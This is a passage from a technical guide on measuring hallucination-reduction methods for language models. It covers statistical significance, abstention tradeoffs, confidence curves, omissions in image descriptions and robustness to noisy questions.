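Sun concludes that memorized test questions inflated the add-on's original gain, but another run with the same overlap showed no gain, as the first section noted. Scores in that run's experiment move in steps of half a point, which suggests it used 200 test questions. The scores for the best and worst training sets differed by 3 points, or six questions, so the experiment was too small to show how much a given overlap affects scores.

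Developers should train and tune on one set of questions and report results on another. For input-level methods, tuning includes choosing the wording of an instruction, the example answers in a prompt, the number of passages to retrieve and the threshold of a filter. Retrieval from the open web adds another risk, because the search may find a page that lists the benchmark's questions with their answers.

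Overlap with the model's original training data is harder to rule out. *Chasing Shadows* treats such leakage as likely in most cases, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Leakage can make a method look worse as well as better. A model that has memorized the answers has a high baseline, which leaves little room for improvement. This may be why QueryBandits learned to leave well-known benchmark questions unchanged.

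### How many questions are enough

The most efficient test runs the same questions with and without the method and counts the verdicts that change. A win is a question that only the method gets right, and a loss is one that only the baseline gets right. Questions with the same verdict on both sides show nothing about which is better. A quick check for chance is

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

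If z lies between about −2 and 2, chance could explain the difference. Sun's add-on had 72 wins and 88 losses, so z = −16/√160 = −1.3. Self-critique had 68 wins and 43 losses, so z = 25/√111 = 2.4.

The standard error describes how much the measured gain would typically vary between samples of questions. It depends on the share of verdicts that change, d, and the gain, G. For the add-on, d = 160/817 = 0.196 and G = −16/817 = −0.020, so

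standard error = √((d − G²)/n) = √(0.195/817) = 0.0155

or about 1.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from −5.0 to +1.1 points. Sun got almost the same interval with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the 817 questions thousands of times and recalculates the gain for each.

The same quantities show how large a test has to be. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain G at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of questions is

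n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − G²)/G²

For a gain of 2 points with d = 0.196, this gives 7.84 × 0.195/0.0004, or about 3,800 questions. TruthfulQA has fewer than a quarter of that number. The table shows how many questions other cases require.

| Gain to detect | 10% of verdicts change | 19.6% change | 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,300 | 31,400 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,800 | 7,800 |
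| 5 points | 310 | 610 | 1,250 |

Using the same questions for the baseline and the method matters a great deal. If each answered a different set, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 9,400 questions per set. Sun gives 4.8 points as the smallest reliably detectable effect, but attributes it to 817 questions in one place and to 200 in another. The formula gives 4.3 points for 817 questions and 8.6 for 200, so 4.8 can be roughly right only for the full 817-question test.

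A reader can sometimes apply the check without the full data. Shim and colleagues' question editor gained 2.0 points on 500 HaluEval examples, a net gain of ten answers. With that gain, z reaches 1.96 only if at most 26 verdicts changed in total. Editing the questions could easily change more than that, and the gain could then be due to chance.

Repeated runs add information, but less than new questions do. Sun found that scores varied by about 1.3 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. If a model answers each of 200 questions five times, the study still has only 200 questions. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) describes a cluster bootstrap for repeated answers, which keeps all the answers to one question together when drawing new samples.

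Trying many methods or settings makes a lucky result more likely. If 15 useless methods each have an independent 5 percent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 54 percent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. Sun compared three methods with the baseline on the full test, so the corrected threshold would be 1.7 percent. The only significant result, for self-critique, had a p-value of 2.1 percent, slightly above that threshold.

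### The case for chain-of-thought

Sun considers chain-of-thought the most robust method in the study, although its gain varied with the benchmark. It is an input-level method because it only adds an instruction. On Llama-3-8B it gained 19.4 points on HaluEval's questions, 12.0 on TruthfulQA and 5.6 on TriviaQA. On Qwen2.5-7B it gained substantially on HaluEval and TriviaQA (see the first section) and lost 0.6 points on TruthfulQA, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

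Chain-of-thought's 12.0-point gain on TruthfulQA with Llama is less certain than it looks, because a similar gain from self-critique was much smaller on the full test. In a separate experiment with 200 questions, self-critique gained 12.5 points, a net 25 answers. On all 817 questions it also gained a net 25 answers, or 3.1 points. If the 817 included those 200 and the set-up was the same, self-critique had no net gain on the other 617. The 200 questions may have been unusually favorable, or the set-up may have changed. In either case, chain-of-thought's gain could shrink too, and Sun gives no confidence interval for it on the full test.

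The gains on the other benchmarks are better supported. The smallest, Llama's gain on TriviaQA, was a net 28 answers out of 500, which would be significant unless more than about 200 verdicts changed. However, switching judges weakened the add-on's result more than any other check, and Sun did not publish the effect of that switch for chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought's gain also tended to be smaller where the baseline was high, at about 2 points for a baseline of 90 percent. It may be smaller still for the many current models that reason before answering without being told to.

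### A checklist for reading a result

1. Find the unaided model's score on the same questions. Check whether a free alternative, such as a fixed instruction or blank text of the same length, does as well.
2. Compare the tested model with the one you plan to use. If yours starts with a much higher score, expect a different gain and possibly a loss.
3. Look for human grades on a sample of answers from both sides, and for results from a second judge.
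4. Compare answer lengths and refusal rates with and without the method.
5. Read ten test questions and decide whether your users would ask anything like them. Check that nobody trained or tuned the method on the test set.
6. Count the wins and losses and calculate z. If the paper gives only averages, ask for the results by question.
7. Find out how many methods and settings the researchers tried, and whether the gain appears on a second benchmark.

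## Telling fewer errors from fewer answers

A method can lower the hallucination rate just by making the model answer less often. Sun's add-on, for example, showed a small gain that became a loss once refusals were excluded. Whether declining to answer helps depends on which answers are lost and how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

### What a halved error rate can hide

In this invented example, a developer asks the same 1,000 questions with and without a method.

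| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 720 | 180 | 100 |
| Method | 510 | 90 | 400 |

The method halves the hallucination rate, from 18 to 9 percent, when refusals are included in the total. Among the answers the model still gives, the share that are wrong falls from 20 to 15 percent, so a reader has only slightly more reason to trust any one of them. Users also lose 210 right answers.

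Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. The baseline then scores 720 − 180L and the method scores 510 − 90L. The method scores higher when 90L is more than 210, that is, when L is greater than about 2.3.

L depends on how the model is used. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a made-up meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for an elevator. A programmer who immediately runs each suggested line of code will notice most errors, so L may be below 1. A nurse looking up a dose would want the model to decline to answer unless it is almost certain to be right.

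Declining can also lose points. If each declined question goes to an employee and we deduct 0.2 points for this, the method in the example has to make up for another 300 × 0.2 = 60 points, so L has to exceed 3.

### How grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks reward guessing, as the first section noted, because they in effect set L to zero. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

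p − L(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores zero, answering has a higher expected score than declining when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 0, any guess with some chance of success is worth making. The model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure with L = 1, more than 75 percent with L = 3, and more than 90 percent with L = 9.

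In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Letting a model search documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing useful.

The 2026 version adds an experiment that tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer was kept; otherwise the model declined to answer. This check happens after the model answers, so it isn't an input-level method, but the same calculation applies. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is the value of L above which the check is worth using.

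| Model | Right, unaided | Wrong, unaided | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 0.3 |

The check offers a far better tradeoff than the invented method, since it is worth using even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right answer does good. But it lowered accuracy on all four models, so they would score lower with it on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

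Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. This is also an input-level method, and it requires almost no extra computation. In one version, they told the models that declining earned half the credit of a right answer, which is equivalent to L = 1. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose from 5 to 18 points for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, and by 3 and 7 points for the other two models. For Grok 4 and Claude, the added text worked about as well as the consistency check alone, which needs three calls to the model instead of one.

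Stating the penalty for a mistake doesn't always stop models from guessing too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

The experiment gives weaker support to Kalai and colleagues' claim that, with an open rubric, the mitigation helps at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, they replaced the mitigation with a different procedure that picks the better of two answers and never declines, so that result doesn't show that a method that makes models decline can also raise accuracy. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so ordinary questions without a rubric are closer to actual use.

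### Moving along the curve or improving it

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, a May 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues, argues that models guess because they can't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, as well as because of incentives. A new scoring rule might lead a model to decline more often, but the model would still decline many questions that it would have answered correctly.

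Calibration and discrimination are different properties of a model's confidence. Calibration means that answers given with 60 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that reports 60 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

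AUROC, which the previous section used for detectors, measures discrimination. Yona and colleagues find values between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25 percent of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. In the simulation, the share withheld was still about 28 percent at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at about 0.95.

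Each confidence threshold gives one combination of right and wrong answers, and all the thresholds together form a curve. A method that only makes the model more cautious moves it to another point on the same curve, which the developer could have reached by raising the threshold. A method improves the curve if it gives more right answers at the same error rate. Yona and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole curve, because readers can't tell from a single point whether a method improved the curve or only moved the model along it.

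The table for the invented example adds two ways of withholding 300 of the baseline's 900 answers, so that the baseline declines as many questions as the method does.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, random answers withheld | 480 | 120 | 400 | 20.0% |
| Method | 510 | 90 | 400 | 15.0% |
| Baseline, least confident answers withheld | 523 | 77 | 400 | 12.8% |

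The last row assumes an AUROC of 0.71, with the confidence scores of right and wrong answers forming two bell curves of equal width. The method beats random refusal, so it identifies doubtful answers to some extent. But refusing whenever a modestly accurate confidence score falls below a threshold does slightly better, so the method hasn't improved the curve.

A model can also hedge, giving an answer while making clear that it may be wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, so a model could keep its uncertain answers and label them as such. Many users would prefer a labeled guess to a refusal. But under this definition, a method that puts "I think" in front of every answer would reduce the hallucination rate to zero without correcting any errors. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues require the hedge to match how likely the model is to contradict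 itself if asked again. A developer who accepts hedged answers should therefore report them separately and check that they are wrong more often than the unhedged ones.

### Saying less about a picture

In longer answers, a model can avoid errors by saying less, without refusing anything. Asked to describe a photo of a kitchen, it can mention the table and leave out the smaller things on it, which it is more likely to get wrong. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested how far this explains the success of six methods for vision-language models. All six act on decoding or on the model's internal signals, so the results are limited evidence about input-level methods themselves, but the same measurement problem applies to any method tested on image descriptions.

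Fazli and colleagues used two benchmarks that measure both errors and omissions:

- CHAIR compares the objects named in a description with a list of those in the photo. It reports the share of descriptions that name at least one absent object. Recall is the share of the listed objects that the description mentions. The test used 500 photos.
- AMBER does much the same with 1,004 images, but its hallucination rate also covers wrong attributes and relations between objects. Its measure of completeness, called Cover, is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.

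On LLaVA-NeXT, one of the three models, the hallucination rate and completeness tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Each correlation is based on only seven points (the unaided model and the six methods), too few for a correlation below about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The pattern is fairly consistent on CHAIR, where the published scores for the other two models give correlations of 0.90 and 0.79, but less so on AMBER, where they give 0.77 and 0.20.

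Two methods from Fazli's own group, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on LLaVA-NeXT while preserving recall. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image, and the second is recall.

| Model | Unaided | CAAC | CEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 / 64.7 | 30.0 / 64.8 | 30.6 / 64.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 31.0 / 68.6 |
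| InstructBLIP | 50.8 / 75.7 | 38.6 / 72.8 | 30.4 / 69.2 |

Recall held steady only where errors fell slightly. CAAC's 3.0-point reduction on LLaVA-NeXT amounts to a net 15 fewer faulty descriptions out of 500, which could be chance. On the other models, both methods removed many more errors, but the descriptions also left out more of what was in the photo. That may still be a good trade. On InstructBLIP, CEI cut the share of faulty descriptions by 20.4 points and recall by 6.5. Testing whether the method improved the tradeoff between errors and recall would require asking the model without it for a shorter description and comparing the two at equal recall.

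Text length is a poor proxy for recall. On LLaVA-NeXT, a method called AFTER lengthened the average description from 173 to 216 tokens, but the descriptions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the photos.

Fazli and colleagues also checked whether the methods affected other abilities. They used MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that a model can't answer without looking at the image. Overall accuracy fell in 13 of the 18 combinations of method and model and rose in 5, with changes ranging from −3.7 to +1.8 points. Scores for perceiving fine detail fell in 14 of the 18.

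Some of the larger score changes on MMStar mean little because the model was mostly guessing to begin with. The method AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science score by 10.4. Without any method, the model scored 19.6 percent in mathematics and 25.2 percent in science, while random guessing among four options gets 25 percent.

Fazli and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters and kept each method's default settings, even on models it hadn't been tuned for. Larger or newer models may respond differently. The default settings may explain why VCD, an older method, made hallucination worse on all three models.

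### When the user wants invention

A story about a photo may need people and objects that aren't in the picture, so including them isn't necessarily an error, but CHAIR would count each one as a hallucination. In *VOPE*, Long, Shan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate invention from error by asking the model, after it had written its story, whether each object it mentioned was in the photo.

This gives two error rates. Hal-D is how often an object is absent when the model says it is in the photo, and Hal-I is how often an object is in the photo when the model says it is absent. A model that brings up a dragon and correctly says the photo doesn't contain one makes no error under either measure.

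Long and colleagues applied five existing methods, which again act on decoding or internal signals, to LLaVA-1.5. Some reduced Hal-D, but none substantially reduced Hal-I, and several increased it. The table shows percentages for three of the methods on the story-writing task. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| | Hal-D | Hal-I | Absent objects among all mentioned | Absent objects recognized as absent | Present objects wrongly denied |
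|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 19.6 | 13.6 | 25 | 28 | 1.5 |
| VCD | 17.7 | 19.1 | 25 | 37 | 2.9 |
| HALC | 17.6 | 15.1 | 23 | 31 | 1.7 |
| VTI | 12.1 | 25.5 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |

Long and colleagues conclude that the methods don't address how models judge the things they have imagined. The last three columns suggest a simpler explanation. With VTI, which has the lowest Hal-D, the stories mentioned far fewer absent objects. Hal-I nearly doubled mostly because this left fewer inventions for the model to recognize correctly, while it wrongly denied only slightly more of the objects in the photo. With VCD, the stories contained as much invention as before, but the model answered "no" more readily whether or not the object was in the photo. That looks like trading one kind of error for another. Neither change would help someone who wants a good story, although the evidence comes from a single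 older model.

### Comparing at equal abstention

A developer can run the following test on any method that affects how often the model answers.

1. Run the baseline and the method on the same questions. Count right, wrong and declined answers separately, and hedged answers too if the system allows them. For summaries and image descriptions, count false statements and the share of the important content covered.
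2. Give each baseline answer a confidence score. With a rented model that returns only text, one way is to ask the question several more times and count how many answers agree with the first.
3. Withhold the baseline's least confident answers until it declines as many questions as the method does. If several answers tie at the cutoff, choose among them at random.
4. Compare the right and wrong answers that remain. If the method has no more right answers than the baseline, the threshold does the job without it.
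5. Repeat the comparison at several levels of abstention, which requires a confidence score for the method's answers as well. Then choose a point on the better curve according to L.

Step 3 uses only the number of refusals, not the correct answers, so it involves no oracle selection. Step 5 uses the correct answers to choose the final threshold, so the developer should confirm that choice on new questions. The developer should also check whether small differences could be due to chance, using the method from the previous section. In the invented example, the threshold's lead of 13 right answers would be significant only if at most 43 verdicts differed between the two.

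Another useful comparison is the baseline with the scoring rule added to the question, as in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. A method that needs extra models or several calls should do better than that one added sentence.

The procedure is also fair to methods that make a model answer more often. Supplying documents or zooming in on an image can turn refusals into right answers and add a few wrong ones, so the hallucination rate across all questions, including refused ones, may rise even though users are better off. To test such a method, the developer withholds the model's least confident answers until it declines as often as the version without the method. If it then gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than that version, the method has improved the curve.

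## Testing with misspelt, incomplete and garbled questions

Benchmark questions are usually complete and correctly spelled, but real users mistype, leave words out and dictate to phones that transcribe them wrongly. These accidental errors, called noise, can increase or decrease a method's gain. A method that repairs questions may gain more on noisy ones because there is more to repair, while a method that searches documents may gain less because one wrong letter in a name can lead the search to the wrong page.

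### Collecting and simulating noise

A tester can collect noise from people or have a program imitate it.

| Noise | Example | From people | From a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | WHat has a Lama determied to do? | Ask them to retype questions; extract corrections from Wikipedia's edit history | Replace letters with neighboring keys; swap or double letters |
| Missing words | minimum wage france | Take queries from search logs; ask people to reword questions | Delete words at random |
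| Speech recognition | what has a llama determined to do | Record people reading questions aloud and transcribe the recordings | Use a synthetic voice |
| Dialect | He been knowing that, so why he ask? | Ask native speakers | Apply grammar rules or use a language model |
| Mixed languages | ¿Is the bank open mañana? | Ask bilingual people | Use a language model |

The two Lama examples are from *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021), which compared real and simulated noise. For the real noise, three people retyped questions without seeing their own typing, so that they couldn't correct it, and three people read questions aloud for a speech recognizer. For the simulated noise, a program added neighboring-key typos to about a quarter of the words, and a synthetic voice read the questions. The table shows the effect on RoBERTa, a 2019 model that finds answers in a supplied passage.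 It scored 84.4 out of 100 on the clean questions.

| Noise | Wrong words, simulated | Wrong words, real | Points lost, simulated | Points lost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 23.9% | 7.4% | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Speech | 16.6% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 10.8 |

The simulation overstated the harm from typing errors about sevenfold and understated the harm from speech more than threefold. A lower error rate would make the simulated typing more realistic. Speech is harder to simulate, because a synthetic voice pronounces everything clearly.

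Researchers disagree about how much noise is realistic. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) treats damage to about 30 percent of the words as closest to real users' text, partly because a quarter of the words on Twitter are missing from standard dictionaries. But according to the same source, 17 percent of the words in edited English are missing too. The difference is 8 points, close to the 7.4 percent that Ravichander and colleagues measured for typing.

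In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers found that simulating their dialects by applying grammar rules directly produced exaggerated and often antiquated versions. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) used human-annotated mixed-language questions in 16 language pairs, and performance dropped by about 11 percent on average.

### How POaaS edits a question

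POaaS, the question editor by Shim and colleagues, is meant for small models that run on phones and other devices. Its three helper models are a Cleaner for spelling and grammar, a Paraphraser for awkward wording, and a Fact-Adder, which puts up to three short facts in front of the question. The system works in five steps:

1. Simple rules score the question from 0 to 1 for typing errors, completeness, fluency and clarity. A high typo score is bad, while high scores on the other three are good.
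2. A skip gate passes good questions to the main model unchanged.
3. For the remaining questions, the system calls the Cleaner if the typo score is above 0.30, the Fact-Adder if completeness is below 0.70, and the Paraphraser if fluency is below 0.80. It can call more than one.
4. A guard model checks each edit. It rejects a correction that adds information or removes a condition, for example. Further rules limit how far the text may change and how much it may grow.
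5. The system merges the accepted edits: first the Cleaner's, then the Paraphraser's, then the facts. If it has rejected every edit, it uses the original question.

Change is measured as drift, which is 1 minus the similarity between the old and new text. Drift is normally limited to 0.15 for the Cleaner's edits and 0.08 for the Paraphraser's. The final text can be at most 2.4 times as long as the original. These limits reduce the risk that a rewrite changes the question's meaning.

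These checks can also block useful corrections. The system adds up to 0.2 to the drift if an edit loses numbers, quotations, links or two-word names from the original. Correcting "Albrt Einstein" to "Albert Einstein" counts as losing a name. If the name is the only such item in the question, the edit gets the full 0.2 penalty, which alone exceeds the Cleaner's normal limit. The limit is higher for questions with many typing errors, but Shim and colleagues don't give the higher values.

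### Working through the thresholds

The typo score is the sum of these penalties:

| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Each detected misspelling, up to eight | 0.04 |
| Starts with a question word but has no question mark | 0.05 |
| At least 90 percent of letters in the same case | 0.05 |
| Many words of one or two letters | 0.08 |

Seven misspellings give a score of 7 × 0.04 = 0.28, which is too low to call the Cleaner unless another fault adds to the score. An eighth raises it to 0.32, which is enough. Read literally, the rule on letter case also applies to many ordinary sentences, so it may often add another 0.05.

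The noisy question from the first section, "what yaer did FDA aprove frist ebola", has three misspellings and no question mark, and 90 percent of its letters are lowercase. If the system detects all three misspellings, the typo score is 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.22. Completeness is 0.75 and fluency is 1. With these scores, the system calls none of the helpers, and the question reaches the model uncorrected.

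The skip gate uses an overall quality score:

q = 1 − max(typo, 0.70 − completeness, 0.80 − fluency, 0.70 − clarity)

Negative terms count as zero. The system skips a question if q is above 0.75 and the typo score is below 0.20. Under the printed penalties, completeness can't fall below 0.55, so its term is at most 0.15. The terms for fluency and clarity are smaller. The typo score alone therefore decides whether the system skips a question. Without a detected misspelling, the typo score is at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.18, so the system should skip every correctly spelled question, however incomplete it is.

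The printed rules conflict with the published results. FActScore, one of the factuality tests, uses requests such as "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie." This request has a typo score of zero, so POaaS should leave it unchanged, yet its largest factuality gain was on FActScore. Shim and colleagues also report an average of 1.4 helper calls per question. The software they tested probably followed different rules from the printed ones, so anyone who rebuilds POaaS from the paper may get different results.

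### Results on clean and damaged questions

On clean questions, POaaS raised the share of answers that the judge passed as free of hallucination. Besides the 2.0 points on HaluEval mentioned earlier, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points on HalluLens and 5.4 on FActScore. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points on each.

Each test had 500 questions, so the FActScore gain is a net 27 answers, from 83 to 110. The z value from the section on checking a reported gain is at least 1.9 and probably much higher. A gain of 1.4 points is a net seven answers, which would be significant only if at most 12 verdicts changed. Shim and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so some of the gains could come from more cautious answers.

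To test the effect of noise, they randomly deleted 5, 10 or 15 percent of the words in the questions, or replaced the same share with unrelated words. The table shows the percentage of questions the smaller model answered correctly. The last column shows how far each score is from the 63.7 percent it got on clean questions without POaaS.

| Damage | Without POaaS | With POaaS | Gain | Still lost |
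|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 66.0 | 2.3 | – |
| 5% deleted | 52.4 | 58.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 10% deleted | 45.8 | 52.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| 15% deleted | 40.2 | 47.6 | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| 5% replaced | 59.2 | 63.2 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% replaced | 54.6 | 59.4 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 15% replaced | 48.8 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 9.1 |

POaaS recovers more points as the deletion rate rises, but the remaining loss grows faster. It recovers about half of what the model loses at 5 percent deletion and less than a third at 15 percent. A developer who saw only the 7.4-point gain might miss that the model still gets more than half of the questions wrong.

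These figures are averages over three tests of task accuracy, not hallucination: BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school math) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). According to the introduction, POaaS also recovers performance on factuality benchmarks under noise, but the paper reports no factuality figures for damaged questions in either the main text or the appendices. The caption of the ablation table, which shows results with parts of the system removed, mentions all six benchmarks, but the table's values for the full system are identical to the three-task averages.

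The ablation nevertheless shows that the Cleaner helps most when words are missing. With 10 percent of words deleted, the full system gained 7.0 points on the smaller model. The Cleaner alone gained 5.8, the Paraphraser 0.8 and the Fact-Adder 0.4. On clean questions the order was reversed, with the Fact-Adder gaining 1.9 points, the Paraphraser 1.3 and the Cleaner 0.2. A developer worried only about noise could therefore try the Cleaner by itself and compare it with an ordinary spelling checker, which Shim and colleagues did not test.

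### Do deleted and replaced words resemble mistakes?

Neither kind of damage produces a misspelling, although Shim and colleagues present both as approximations of typos and noisy text. The main test therefore leaves out the errors that readers would expect the Cleaner to fix, given its name. Under the rules as printed, the Cleaner wouldn't even have run on a question whose only damage was missing words.

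Random deletion is equally likely to remove any word, whereas people who write in a hurry tend to keep the important ones. If a math problem contains three numbers that the model needs, deleting 15 percent of the words leaves all three in place with a probability of about 0.85³ = 0.61, so about 39 percent of such problems become unsolvable. Editing the question therefore cannot recover all of the remaining loss in accuracy. When a number is missing, the model should ask for it, but the accuracy score counts that as an error, just like a wrong guess.

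It is also unclear what the Cleaner restored. Its guard is supposed to reject new information, so it should restore mainly small words such as "the" and "of". But when Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) removed articles and prepositions from questions in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, the average accuracy of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters changed by less than a point on each of six benchmarks, including GSM8K. The Cleaner's gain of nearly 6 points is therefore surprising, and someone should repeat the Cleaner test before relying on its result.

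Random replacement roughly imitates automatic correction and speech recognition, which also put a wrong word in place of the right one. But their mistakes usually look or sound like the original and are harder to notice. In a legal question in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), simulated typing errors turned "on demand" into "no demand", which a spelling check would miss because both words are spelled correctly. In the POaaS test, replacement did less harm than deletion, although both remove the same number of original words, and Shim and colleagues don't explain why.

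Hu and colleagues found that typing errors had little effect until about 12 percent of the words contained one, after which accuracy fell sharply. Errors did more harm when concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of a fifth of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of half the words. On 164 math problems, typing errors from hitting neighboring keys lowered the score of the model Qwen3-8B by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with it. A spelling corrector may therefore do little for current models that reason before answering.

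Spoken phrasing was harder to repair. Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions as someone might say them, with hesitations and false starts, which lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Removing the hesitations did not recover any of the lost accuracy. Compressing the spoken version into concise text was the most harmful change they tested, lowering accuracy by about 15 points, partly because it sometimes changed the question. The speech was simulated, but the result suggests that developers who automatically tidy dictated questions may make the answers less accurate.

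### Noise and hallucination

There is little direct evidence on whether noise makes models hallucinate, rather than just making them less accurate. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests with hidden or visible faults. When a request misspelled the name of a real software package, the models fabricated something in 14 percent of cases, one of the lowest rates in the study. But ten of the twelve requests involving packages that don't exist in npm, the main JavaScript collection, fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. The models may have handled misspellings better because the error was visible, whereas the nonexistent packages had correctly formed names.

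Missing information seems more dangerous. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models on questions that no longer made clear which person or thing they referred to. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases. Otherwise they guessed, and they were less accurate than on the original questions but expressed doubt no more often. A cleaner that turns such a question into a fluent sentence could make matters worse by hiding the missing information.

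### Why prompt search did worse than nothing

Shim and colleagues compared POaaS with three automatic prompt search methods, which test many versions of an instruction on example questions and then put the best one in front of every user's question. OPRO gives a model the earlier instructions with their scores and prompts it to write a better one. EvoPrompt combines and alters good instructions over several generations. PromptWizard has a model criticize an instruction and write an improved version.

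All three methods did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The table shows the smaller model's scores and the number of tokens each method added to the input.

| Method | BBH | Factuality, average | Accuracy, 15% deleted | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 0 |
| EvoPrompt | 35.8 | 43.6 | 32.4 | 4,180 |
| OPRO | 32.4 | 42.7 | 29.2 | 2,840 |
| PromptWizard | 10.4 | 41.3 | 20.4 | 3,520 |
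| POaaS | 46.0 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 48 |

This result is weak evidence about prompt search in general, because the setup was unfavorable to it. The small model had to write, criticize and score its own instructions. The OPRO paper, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), reported that OPRO's instructions beat human-written ones on GSM8K and BBH, sometimes by more than 50 percent. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) then found that small models are poor at improving their own prompts. Developers can avoid this problem by having a large model run the search once and giving the finished instruction to the small one, but Shim and colleagues ruled that out to keep the comparison realistic for on-device use. They also ran shorter searches than some of the original papers.

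The long prompts probably did some harm as well, since they gave a small model thousands of extra tokens to process. But length isn't the whole explanation, because EvoPrompt added the most text and did the least harm.

PromptWizard's score on BBH may have fallen to 10.4 percent because each answer was limited to 512 tokens. Many BBH questions require "True", "False" or the letter of an option, so guessing would probably score higher. A structured prompt probably led to long answers that were cut off before the result. On GSM8K, where the grader accepted the last number in the text, PromptWizard lost only 4.8 points. Reading a few answers would show whether they were cut off.

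Searching for a better fixed instruction wouldn't restore a word missing from a particular question, because the instruction is the same for every question. POaaS edits each question separately, which takes about 0.95 seconds on average.

### Noisy questions in retrieval systems

Noise in a question can also do harm through retrieval, because the search can fail before the model has read anything. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human wording. The researchers had 12 people reword 600 benchmark questions twice each, then gave the rewordings to systems in which the model decides when to search. They also made simulated versions with spelling errors.

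In one experiment, the best system correctly answered 59.2 percent of the original questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several pages. It answered 45.8 percent correctly when the questions contained simulated spelling errors and 43.4 percent when people had reworded them. The human versions were shorter, and the system's later searches drifted further from the subject. In up to 55 percent of cases, at least one of the two altered versions changed the model's decision on whether to search.

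The true losses may be smaller. Jang and colleagues tested the original wording on 500 questions per dataset but had people reword only 100 of them, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. In one of their examples, the original question asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier. The reworded version asks who was born first, so a correct reply would name a person, but the grader looks for a film title. But the 12 people who reworded the questions were researchers who had seen the original question and its answer, whereas a real user wouldn't know the answer and might leave out more.

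When users speak their questions, garbled names seem to be the main problem. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, ran questions spoken in four synthetic accents through speech recognition. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 87 to 96 percent of the questions whose answers got worse contained a garbled name. A more elaborate system, which linked related names and searched repeatedly, usually still scored higher than a simple one, but noise lowered its score by 36 to 67 percent more. Most of the loss remained after two simple text repairs. A retrieval method's advantage on clean questions may therefore shrink on noisy ones, even if the method remains the better choice.

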